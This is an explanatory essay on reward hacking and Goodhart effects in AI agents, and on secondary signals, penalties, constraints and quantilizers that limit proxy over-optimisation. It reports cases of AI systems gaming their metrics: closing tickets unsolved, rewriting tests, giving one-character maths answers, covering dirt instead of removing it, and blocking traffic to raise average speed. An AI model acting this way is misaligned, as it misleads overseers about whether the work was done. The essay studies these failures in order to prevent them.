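# Constraining proxy-optimising AI agents with secondary signals

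## Proxies, over-optimisation and the idea of a secondary signal

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal people have set for it. Designers usually express the goal as a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule by which it picks an action in each situation) to increase that number. Designers often cannot measure what they really want, or can measure it only a few times, so they reward something easier to measure and rely on the two improving together. They generally do, up to a point. Beyond that point, the agent's score keeps rising while the result gets worse, and designers look for another measurement to constrain the agent.

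Suppose a firm uses an agent to answer its customer-support inbox. The firm's true objective is to solve its customers' problems, but checking this would mean phoning them weeks later. It instead rewards the agent for the number of tickets it closes each day, which the ticketing software already counts. This count is the proxy. At first nothing looks wrong, because an agent that solves problems also closes tickets. But the agent can also close a ticket without solving the problem, by sending a plausible stock reply or marking the case as resolved without replying. Scoring well on the proxy while serving the true objective badly is called reward hacking. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. A manager who read the complaints as well as the ticket count would probably notice. The complaints would then be a secondary signal, which is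 a further measurement used to restrain the pursuit of the proxy.

In language model training, the proxy is commonly either a reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer) or a second language model acting as judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that drafts clinical notes. A physician's review is the real test of a note, but it costs too much to review every draft this way, so developers use an AI judge to score the drafts instead.

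### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it as a lever. Most people know a later and blunter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, pulled apart four mechanisms, which often occur together:

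- *Regressional*: any proxy contains some noise, so choosing the highest score means choosing partly for luck. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item.
- *Extremal*: hard selection moves the system into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather and read too low in a gale beyond its design limits.
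- *Causal*: acting on the system changes the link that made the proxy informative. Someone who fills a windy valley with windmills on the strength of last year's readings slows the wind.
- *Adversarial*: another party with goals of its own exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The support agent that marks unanswered tickets as resolved is gaming its metric, much as people bred cobras to collect the bounty on them. The mechanism matters because noise alone only requires adjusting the score downwards, while with the other three, further effort can cause harm.

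### How the two scores part

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers, scores them all with the proxy and keeps the top one. Raising n strengthens the optimisation. As n increases, the proxy score typically keeps rising, while the true score rises more slowly, levels off and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew the best-known version of this plot in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every level of optimisation pressure would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", score. They labelled pairs of answers with this model and used the labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning,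 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They measured the pressure as a divergence, meaning how far the optimised policy's answers had moved from those of the starting policy. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where α is the early gain per unit of distance and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. They chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more pressure.

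For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the turning point for reinforcement learning at around 10 nats (the unit of divergence) on tasks such as summarisation. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach that divergence.

Gao and colleagues attributed the curve's downturn mainly to the extremal mechanism, because noise alone would not cause it. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a rise in the proxy would on average still bring a rise in gold, shrunk by the ratio of the gold score's variance to the total variance. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain would be real. Their example of the extremal mechanism is answer length. Longer answers may be better among those in a reward model's training data, but the model goes on rewarding length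 far beyond the range where that was true. They thought their own models were too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

These results are now old, and they have a limitation acknowledged in the original paper. The "true" score came from a larger reward model, so the curves show how a small model's judgements diverge from a larger model's. The experiment did not measure any difference between the larger model's judgements and what humans want.

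*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work and reports the same rise and fall in training from human feedback, in best-of-n selection, and in direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data. The survey also describes coding agents that rewrite the tests used to check their work, which comes close to the adversarial case that was missing in 2022.

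The survey calls the eventual decline a structural guarantee, which seems too strong. It cites a theorem from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which proves that for best-of-n and similar methods the true score has at most one turning point as optimisation pressure grows. The score could therefore rise and then fall, but it could also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, is more careful. It treats reward hacking as something to audit for in each system and declines to infer a general trend with model size. It does cite one suggestive comparison, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on a tool-use benchmark, while R1-Zero, its sibling with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

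How far a proxy can usefully be optimised also depends on how much data it was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, squaring the size of the dataset raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

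Checking the proxy beforehand can miss rare errors that optimisation later selects for. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a judge that is right about nearly everything but overrates a few rare, bad outputs. Suppose these make up one answer in a hundred and the judge ranks them above all good ones. A reviewer who looks at twenty randomly sampled answers will miss them about four times in five, while best-of-100 selection will pick one of them 63% of the time.

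Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, in their model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. They also prove that, under a condition on the environment, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy of that size lets a sufficiently limited agent do better than the status quo. Both theorems concern an idealised agent, and the second does not cover every proxy with little information. Still, they suggest that a well-chosen but incomplete proxy can be useful if something limits the agent.

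### Penalties, constraints and stopping rules

P denotes the proxy and C the secondary signal, and high values of C are bad. C can be used in three ways. Under a penalty, the agent maximises P − λC, where λ (lambda) sets how much P the agent will give up to reduce C by one unit. Under a constraint, it maximises P subject to C ≤ k, and no gain in P can justify exceeding the limit k. Under a stopping rule, the agent maximises P alone, while somebody monitors C and halts the optimisation when C crosses a threshold.

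A penalty and a constraint specify different goals, as some invented figures for the support agent show. Suppose training can lead the agent to work in any one of three ways, and the firm counts complaints per day.

| Way of working | Tickets closed (P) | Complaints (C) | P − 1 × C | P − 2 × C | Within C ≤ 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | yes |
| Brisk | 60 | 10 | 50 | 40 | yes |
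| Reckless | 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 | no |

With λ = 1 the penalty selects the reckless way of working, and with λ = 2 the careful one. The limit of ten complaints selects the brisk one. No penalty rate selects brisk, because brisk beats careful only if λ is below 1 and beats reckless only if λ is above 1.5.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same failure occurs in a smooth problem, where every fixed rate leads to one extreme or the other and the best point within the limit lies between them. They also object that penalties make decisions less accountable. Anyone can check a limit of ten complaints, and raising it to fifteen is a visible decision. Lowering λ also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They grant that a penalty suits a soft preference with no natural threshold, which may well describe complaints unless the firm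 has promised to meet a specific limit.

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a penalty rate that the training algorithm adjusts until the agent meets a constraint. The designer chooses the limit, k, and λ starts at zero. After each training step, the algorithm compares C with k. It raises λ in proportion to the excess if C is above k, and lowers it if C is below k, though never below zero. The next step then maximises P minus λ times the amount by which C exceeds k.

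Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty fixed penalty rates across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. When they used the same twenty values as step sizes for the multiplier, fifteen hit it. Of the fixed rates that met the requirement, the one closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the multiplier. They admit that a finer search might have found a good penalty rate, but each attempt requires a full training run.

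With the multiplier method, the agent never settles on brisk in the three-way choice in the table. At λ = 0 the agent is reckless and complaints are 20 over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 4/3, the agent switches to careful and complaints drop to 10 under the limit, so λ falls until the agent turns reckless again. Over time the agent is reckless about one day in three, which gives an average of exactly ten complaints a day, but on each reckless day complaints are three times the limit. This complies if the firm meant its limit as an average, but not if it meant the limit to hold every day. The plain version of the method also fails to settle on the smooth problem that Ramirez and colleagues studied, and they had to damp the changes in λ to make it settle.

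Stopping rules have had less formal treatment. Khalaf and colleagues define a "hacking threshold", the level of optimisation pressure beyond which the true score declines, and give an algorithm that finds it from a sample of true scores, if one is available. The other two devices can have much the same effect as stopping early. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty on distance from the starting policy did little more than end the optimisation sooner.

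### The signal is a measurement too

If the firm adds complaints to the agent's objective, the agent can reduce them by serving people better or by leaving the link to the complaints form out of its replies. Like P, C is a proxy for something the firm cares about, so all four of Goodhart's mechanisms apply to it.

This happens in real training runs. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for correct mathematical answers and, to curb rambling, for short ones. Brevity is much easier to achieve than correctness. One model trained on the sum of the two rewards was asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. It answered only "1", but the correct answer is 4. A larger model trained on the sum solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity earned credit only if the answer was also correct.

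A hard limit on the secondary signal is also vulnerable to over-optimisation. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, had a simulated robot arm choose among N candidate movements, each with a predicted score for progress and another for safety. They deliberately added errors to the predictions. When the two scores were simply added, the robot sometimes took a movement that was predicted to be unsafe, because the progress outweighed the penalty. A strict filter that removed every movement with a predicted violation prevented this. But with errors in the predicted positions of objects, the number of decisions in which an unsafe movement passed the filter rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, because the wider search found more unsafe movements that were predicted to be safe.

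The flawed safety score still helped. When the two scores were added, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1% over all sixty test cases. An accurate safety score would have cut it to 4.5%. A secondary signal can therefore help even when it is wrong, but the agent can also exploit it. If the proxy failed because it was an imperfect measurement under pressure, a second imperfect measurement under pressure from the same agent may fail for the same reason.

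## What a secondary signal must reveal to be useful

Before adding a secondary signal, a designer might look for a better proxy, one that an agent can maximise without doing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when such a proxy exists. It calls a proxy hackable if some policy A scores higher than another policy B on the proxy but lower on the true objective. An agent that switched from B to A would appear to improve while doing worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

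Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, so the true score is the number of clean rooms. Rewarding the robot only for the attic gives a hackable proxy, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and leaves one clean room, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and leaves two. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom gives an unhackable proxy, even though cleaning the kitchen earns no reward. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the first two rooms scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the third scores 1 and is worth 3.

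The safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. If the robot can instead choose at random each day, the attic-and-bedroom proxy that looked safe becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score while lowering the true one.

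This happens in general because a policy's expected score is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. These frequencies are the policy's occupancy measure. If we treat them as the coordinates of a point, each reward function has one direction in which its score rises fastest. Unless the proxy and the true objective share that direction, some small step raises one score and lowers the other, and an agent that can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction can take that step. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. The result still holds for only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because small variations remain possible. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of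 policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective.

The definition may be too strict, as its authors admit, because it counts pairs of policies that no training run would ever come across. For example, a dishwashing reward would be hackable if some policy solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes will not find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and offers one based on correlation instead. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking.

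Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise a reward must limit either the set of possible policies or the optimisation itself. Using a secondary signal C as a penalty on the proxy P gives a single score, P − λC. If C adds up over the agent's actions as P does, this score is another proxy, and it is unhackable over all policies only if it ranks them as the true objective does, so C would have to supply exactly what P leaves out. A constraint, C ≤ k, removes policies from the set. But if some policy stays strictly below the limit, slightly altered versions of it do too, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to those. The constraint can cap the damage, but it doesn't make P safe to maximise within that limit. Restraint therefore has to come from new information about the true objective or from a much smaller set of policies.

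### The informativeness principle

Economists began asking in the 1970s which information about employees is worth having. In their standard model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) whose effort she cannot see. She sees a result, x, which depends on both effort and luck. Paying by results motivates the worker but exposes him to luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to compensate. The employer might also have a second signal, y, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability* that using y can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort that x does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

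A simple version, with only high and low effort, appears in the Nobel lecture by Holmström (2016), *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. Let f_H(x, y) be the probability of seeing x and y together if effort is high, and f_L(x, y) the probability if it is low. The best contract sets the wage w so that

1/u′(w) = b + m × (1 − f_L(x, y)/f_H(x, y))

where u′(w) is the worker's benefit from one more unit of pay, and b and m are positive constants. That benefit shrinks as pay rises, so a higher wage makes the left side larger. The worker therefore earns more when the evidence is likelier under high effort than under low.

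The signal y enters this formula only through the likelihood ratio, f_H/f_L. If y never changes the ratio once the employer has seen x, the best wage ignores y. This is the case when the joint probability splits into two factors,

f(x, y | effort) = g(x | effort) × h(y | x)

so that for any given x, the distribution of y is the same whatever the worker did.

Burglary insurance is an example. Suppose (the figures are invented) that good locks cut the yearly chance of a burglary from 10% to 5% but have no effect on how much a burglar takes. A burglary of any given size is then half as likely with good locks as without, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 whether the burglar takes a bicycle or empties the house. For a year with no burglary, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Whether a burglary happened is therefore evidence about the locks, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. Under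 the best policy, the policyholder pays the same deductible after every burglary, and an insurer that is indifferent to risk covers the rest.

Signals about luck can be useful too. Holmström describes a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs, although the machine can also stop because a part outside his control fails. Knowing which part failed helps in judging his effort from the running time, even though it doesn't measure effort directly. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if the part outside his control failed. Similarly, a firm could judge its support agent's ticket count more accurately if it knew how hard that day's tickets were.

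Any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it is free, because the employer can give it a very small weight. As the weight shrinks, the added risk falls faster than the added incentive. Holmström also points out that a supervisor can check at random, or only after a bad result, and still get an informative signal at lower cost. The principle doesn't establish how valuable a signal is, though, which matters once the signal costs money.

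The 1979 proof also assumes that the worker's main temptation is to do slightly less than he should. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, consider a manager who can invest in a project within the firm's expertise, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a speculative project that interests him. Records of his office hours would expose shirking, but they don't help if the speculative project tempts him, because he turns up at the office anyway. An audit of where the money went would help. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that a signal informative about every possible deviation has value except in rare coincidences, when several temptations balance exactly.

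This objection matters a good deal for AI agents because training can move a policy far from where it began. A signal that detects small lapses may therefore fail to detect the behaviour that the proxy rewards most. For example, if the support firm monitors response times, it will notice an agent that works a little more slowly, but not one that closes tickets unread, since that agent responds very quickly.

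Holmström's model, however, depends on the worker being risk-averse, which an AI agent need not be. If the worker were indifferent to risk, the employer could let him keep the whole result in exchange for a fixed fee. He would then bear the full consequences of his effort and choose the right amount, so she would have no use for y, however informative it was. Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected reward, so an agent is indifferent to risk in its reward unless the designers arrange otherwise. A noisy signal may slow the agent's learning, but the designers don't have to compensate it for bearing the noise.

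Secondary signals are still needed for AI agents, because Holmström's model assumes that x is the employer's own payoff. In that model, the conflict arises because the worker dislikes effort and the employer cannot see it. An AI agent may not dislike effort, but x is only a proxy for what its designers value, and over-optimisation starts when they reward the agent with the whole of x. A model for this case has to separate what the principal values from what she can measure.

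### When the agent can shape the measurements

*Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021) makes that separation. Its model is meant for company executives, who can affect both a firm's real performance and the accounts that describe it. Holmström's worker chooses only effort, which fixes the odds of everything else, whereas the agent in this model chooses the whole joint distribution of the true outcome, T, and the measurements, y. Without incentives, the agent would choose a default distribution. Departing from that default reduces its utility by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions.

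Under these assumptions, if the principal can reward T directly, the best pay depends on T alone and other measurements add nothing. Otherwise it depends on her estimate of T given everything she can measure, and a signal is useful if it improves that estimate. Whether the signal also shows how hard the agent worked no longer matters. If the repairman's employer values running time and can pay him for it, she gains nothing here from knowing which part failed.

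Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, explain why an outcome's informativeness about effort doesn't affect pay when the agent is fully flexible. When effort is a single quantity, changing it shifts the probability of every outcome in a fixed pattern, so each outcome is evidence about effort. A fully flexible agent can move probability from any outcome to any other without changing the rest, so there is no fixed pattern from which to infer effort. Pay then has to match the agent's cost of making each outcome slightly more likely. They prove this for a broad class of cost functions, not only KL divergence, and acknowledge that real agents may be less flexible than their model assumes.

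Bonham and Riggs-Cragun work out a case of "window dressing", which means improving a measurement without improving what it measures. The agent is indifferent to risk, and by default the true outcome T and a single measurement y each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. The best contract discounts the measurement, paying ρy minus a constant. The agent then raises y by ρ on average, but T by only ρ². If ρ is 0.5, the measurement improves by 0.5 and the true outcome by half as much.

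Their general formula also shows what a second measurement can contribute. Let the first measurement be the proxy P, again with a correlation of 0.5 with T. Suppose a second signal C has a correlation of 0.5 with P and none with T. On its own, C is useless for estimating T. But it measures part of P's error, so the best estimate of T becomes two-thirds of P minus one-third of C, which is equivalent to penalising C with λ = 0.5. Without the penalty, C rises by 0.25 as the agent raises P by 0.5. With the penalty, P still rises by 0.5 but C stays where it was, and T rises by about 0.33 instead of 0.25. A secondary signal can therefore help without measuring anything the designers want, as long as it measures part of the proxy's error.

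The flexible model describes a strong optimiser better than Holmström's does, because a more capable agent has more ways to produce one measurement without the others that usually accompany it, such as a closed ticket without a solved problem. An agent with few possible actions may resemble Holmström's worker, whose results all move together. For a more capable agent, evidence of diligence is of little use if the agent can manufacture it. Designers should ask whether the signal still predicts the true outcome when the agent is rewarded for the signal.

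The flexible model is optimistic on this point, however. An agent rewarded only for y has no reason to alter how T relates to y, because doing so would be penalised and bring no reward. For any given value of y, the distribution of T stays as it was by default, so a discount that the principal worked out beforehand remains correct however hard the agent optimises. The only error left is regressional, meaning that part of the measured gain is luck. Extremal error, which Gao and colleagues blamed for the downturn in their curves, cannot occur. This result depends on the cost function, which penalises behaviour in proportion to how unusual it is. For software, a very unusual trick may take no effort to carry out once training has found it.

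### A signal that measures the gap exactly

An ideal secondary signal would measure the whole difference between the proxy and the true objective. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a small simulation with such a signal.

A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. At each of the 40 steps in an episode, the robot can move, vacuum, or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, which the robot must carry to the bin before picking up another. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin. The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty, including those where a rug covers the dirt. The highest possible count is 24.

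Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, and their average sensor readings barely differed. The policy that covered every unit of dirt averaged 24.0 and made no deliveries, while the one that cleaned honestly averaged 23.9 and made 3.6 deliveries on average.

The secondary signal is a cost. It rises by 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, and by 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt can meet one of four fates:

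| Fate of one unit of dirt | Rise in sensor reading (proxy) | Deliveries (true) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy equals the true objective plus the cost. Adding up all the dirt gives the identity

proxy = true + cost

where "proxy" means the rise in the sensor's reading over the episode, not the final reading. A guarantee follows. If a hard limit stops the cost from exceeding K, then

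true ≥ proxy − K

in every episode, and not only on average. If the reading rises by 4 and K is 1, the robot must have delivered at least three units.

Osei used a fixed penalty and did not run the version with a hard limit. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each possible action. Osei trained one copy on the proxy alone and another on the proxy minus twice the cost. Both also received a small bonus for heading towards dirt or the bin, designed not to change which policy is best.

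| | Proxy only | With cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |

The sensor gave the same reading for both agents, although the proxy-only agent had delivered nothing and the penalised agent had delivered two units and covered none. The reading of 23 looks wrong, because the grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells and covering two more should give 22, but the difference in deliveries does not depend on this figure.

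Since P = T + C, the penalised score P − λC equals T + (1 − λ)C. If λ is below 1, covering dirt still raises the score, by 1 − λ per unit. At λ = 1, the score is the true objective, T. Osei's choice of λ = 2 gives T − C, so each covered unit lowers the score by one point.

The robot should also lose a point for dirt it picks up and never delivers, and Osei states that the penalised agent had stopped abandoning dirt. But Osei's check of the identity gives that agent a cost of 1, which must be a unit it was still carrying at the end. Discounting may be the reason. The network discounts future rewards by 5% per step, and picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 arrives only when the episode ends. From 14 steps away, the discounted penalty is 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98. Leaving the small bonus aside, an agent that picks up dirt at least 14 steps before the end therefore comes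 out slightly ahead even if it never reaches the bin. The identity holds for undiscounted totals, but the agent was maximising discounted ones. Osei attributes the undelivered dirt to inefficient navigation, which may also have contributed.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. Half of every batch of the penalised agent's training data also came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning, which Osei added because an agent exploring at random finds the rug much sooner than the route to the bin. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries then fell back towards those of the proxy-only agent despite the penalty. The demonstrations therefore clearly accounted for much of the improvement. Separating their effect from the penalty's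 would require a run with demonstrations and no penalty, which Osei does not report. The results also come from one fixed layout and one final run per agent.

The more basic limitation is that Osei knew both exploits before choosing what to penalise. The simulation has so few actions that the cost signal covers every way to raise the sensor's reading without delivering dirt. If the robot could also blind the sensor, the reading would rise without raising the cost signal, and both the identity and the guarantee would fail. Osei does not claim that the identity holds elsewhere, and leaves open which environments would allow one.

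### From exact signals to partial ones

Osei stresses that the agent learns without ever receiving the true reward, as it would have to wherever designers cannot measure the true objective. This is true of the agent but misleading, because a designer who knows the proxy and the exact gap can subtract the gap from the proxy to get the true objective. With λ = 1, the designer would in effect be rewarding the agent for deliveries. Holmström made a similar remark in 1979 about earlier work on supervisors who can detect any shirking with some probability, calling such supervision "essentially equivalent" to observing the worker's action. The theorem on unhackable proxies supports the same conclusion, since a penalised proxy is safe over all policies only if it ranks them as the true objective does.

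An exact gap signal can still be useful, because the gap is sometimes easier to measure than the objective. Checking the robot's log for uses of the rug could well be simpler than inspecting the bin. If the signal is sometimes too high but never too low, the guarantee that true ≥ proxy − K still holds, although the agent avoids some harmless behaviour. If the signal is too low, deliveries can fall below proxy − K by as much as the signal understates the gap.

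Few designers will have a signal that covers the entire gap, and a partial signal can fall short in two ways. The first is to record only a fixed share, q, of every kind of gap. The penalised score is then T + (1 − λq) × gap, and setting λ to 1/q restores the true objective. In principle, a signal that catches only a tenth of all false closures, whatever their kind, can work as well as one that catches them all if the penalty is ten times as large, because an agent that maximises expected reward treats a one-in-ten chance of losing ten points the same as a certain loss of one.

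A signal may instead record some kinds of gap fully and others not at all. If Osei's penalty had counted covered dirt but not abandoned dirt, the penalised score would have been T + (1 − λ) × covered + abandoned. However large λ is, each abandoned unit still adds a full point. In that simulation the robot can gain at most one point this way, because it can carry only one unit at a time. The support firm's agent has no such limit. Complaints come only from customers who are annoyed enough to write and can find the form, so the agent can leave everyone else's problem unsolved without penalty. Most secondary signals are uneven in this way, so designers need to know how far they can restrain an agent with signals that cover only part of the gap.

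## Keeping the agent close to trusted behaviour

Designers who cannot list the ways a proxy might fail can still measure how far an agent's behaviour has moved from a reference policy they trust, such as an earlier version of the agent or a model that imitates human staff. This distance is the secondary signal. Designers can compute it from samples of what both policies do, without new measurements of the true objective. The distance doesn't show whether an unusual action is good or bad. It is useful because designers usually choose a proxy that works for familiar behaviour, so the proxy's worst errors tend to occur when the agent behaves less like the reference policy.

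### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an early version of this idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximiser would choose the action with the highest expected profit. Taylor's quantilizer instead ranks the reference policy's actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of these at random.

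A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the support firm has a model that imitates its staff, and that one staff reply in 10,000 promises a refund the firm doesn't owe, at a cost of £500. The expected cost is 5p per reply. A quantilizer that picks from the 1% of replies most likely to close the ticket (q = 0.01) could make such promises at most 100 times as often, for an expected cost of at most £5 per reply. The firm can calculate a bound like this without knowing that refunds are the problem, as long as it knows how much harm its staff do on average.

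The cap gives little protection if q is very small. One in a hundred answers was bad, and Dandapanthula and colleagues' judge ranked those above all the good ones. A quantilizer using that judge would give a bad answer 10% of the time with q = 10%, and every time with q = 1%. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

Taylor also proved that no method can offer a better guarantee without knowing more about the harm. If a method makes some action 1,000 times as likely, all the harm might come from that action, which would make expected harm 1,000 times as high. A contributor to *Explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concludes that quantilizing suits designers who know a safe policy but know nothing about the hidden harm except that it is never negative.

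All this depends on the reference policy being safe on average. *When to use quantilization*, another LessWrong post, defends that assumption by arguing that people may forget to penalise some failures, but ought not to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The cap applies to only one decision at a time. If an agent quantilizes ten consecutive replies with q = 10%, a particular ten-reply conversation can become ten billion times as likely. Harm from single replies still rises at most tenfold, but harm that depends on the whole sequence may rise far more. Ranking whole conversations would restore the cap, but the agent would then need to predict and compare entire conversations before starting one.

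### Correlated proxies

A quantilizer doesn't use what the designers know about how good their proxy is. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use that knowledge in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy r-correlated if its reward has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. By their definition, reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy.

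This definition excludes two cases. An agent that maximises the exact opposite of the true objective will do badly, but nobody would call that reward a proxy, and the definition rules it out by requiring a positive correlation. An agent that does tolerably well, though not as well as possible, doesn't count as hacking because the threshold is the reference policy's performance.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, the two objectives are aligned. But a car trained on speed alone stopped on the slip road and stayed there, so that traffic on the motorway never had to let anyone merge. Average speed rose, but the cars stuck behind it never finished their commutes. Human drivers rarely do this, so a penalty for deviating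 from human driving would discourage it.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much such a penalty can guarantee. Let ΔP be the agent's gain over the reference policy on the proxy and ΔT its gain on the true objective, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, χ². To compute it, take the number of times as often the agent does each thing as the reference policy does, subtract 1, and average the result over the agent's behaviour. Then

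ΔT ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proof splits the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behaviour can move the average of any quantity by at most its original standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² of the gain in the proxy, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

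Suppose an agent gains 0.45 on the proxy and its chi-squared divergence is 0.25, so that √χ² is 0.5. If the correlation r is 0.8, at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the gain can be spurious. Dividing the remaining 0.15 by 0.8 gives a guaranteed true improvement of about 0.19. If r is 0.5, the guarantee shrinks to about 0.03. If r is 0.4, it falls to about −0.02, so the agent may be doing worse than the reference policy. The guarantee reaches zero when r is about 0.44.

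In training, the agent maximises its proxy reward minus λ√χ². The theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, so the agent needs less restraint when the proxy is better. Designers can calculate the distance without measuring the true objective, but they need some true scores to estimate the correlation r. If the proxy is a reward model whose mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.8.

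If the right-hand side of the theorem is above zero for a trained agent, that agent has improved on the reference policy. However, the theorem doesn't ensure that any improvement is available. For every value of r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy beats the reference on both the proxy and the true objective, but no policy has a positive guarantee. They also construct cases where maximising the guarantee leads to the best policy.

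### Which distance to use

Developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, normally using the KL divergence between the two models' response probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to this penalty.

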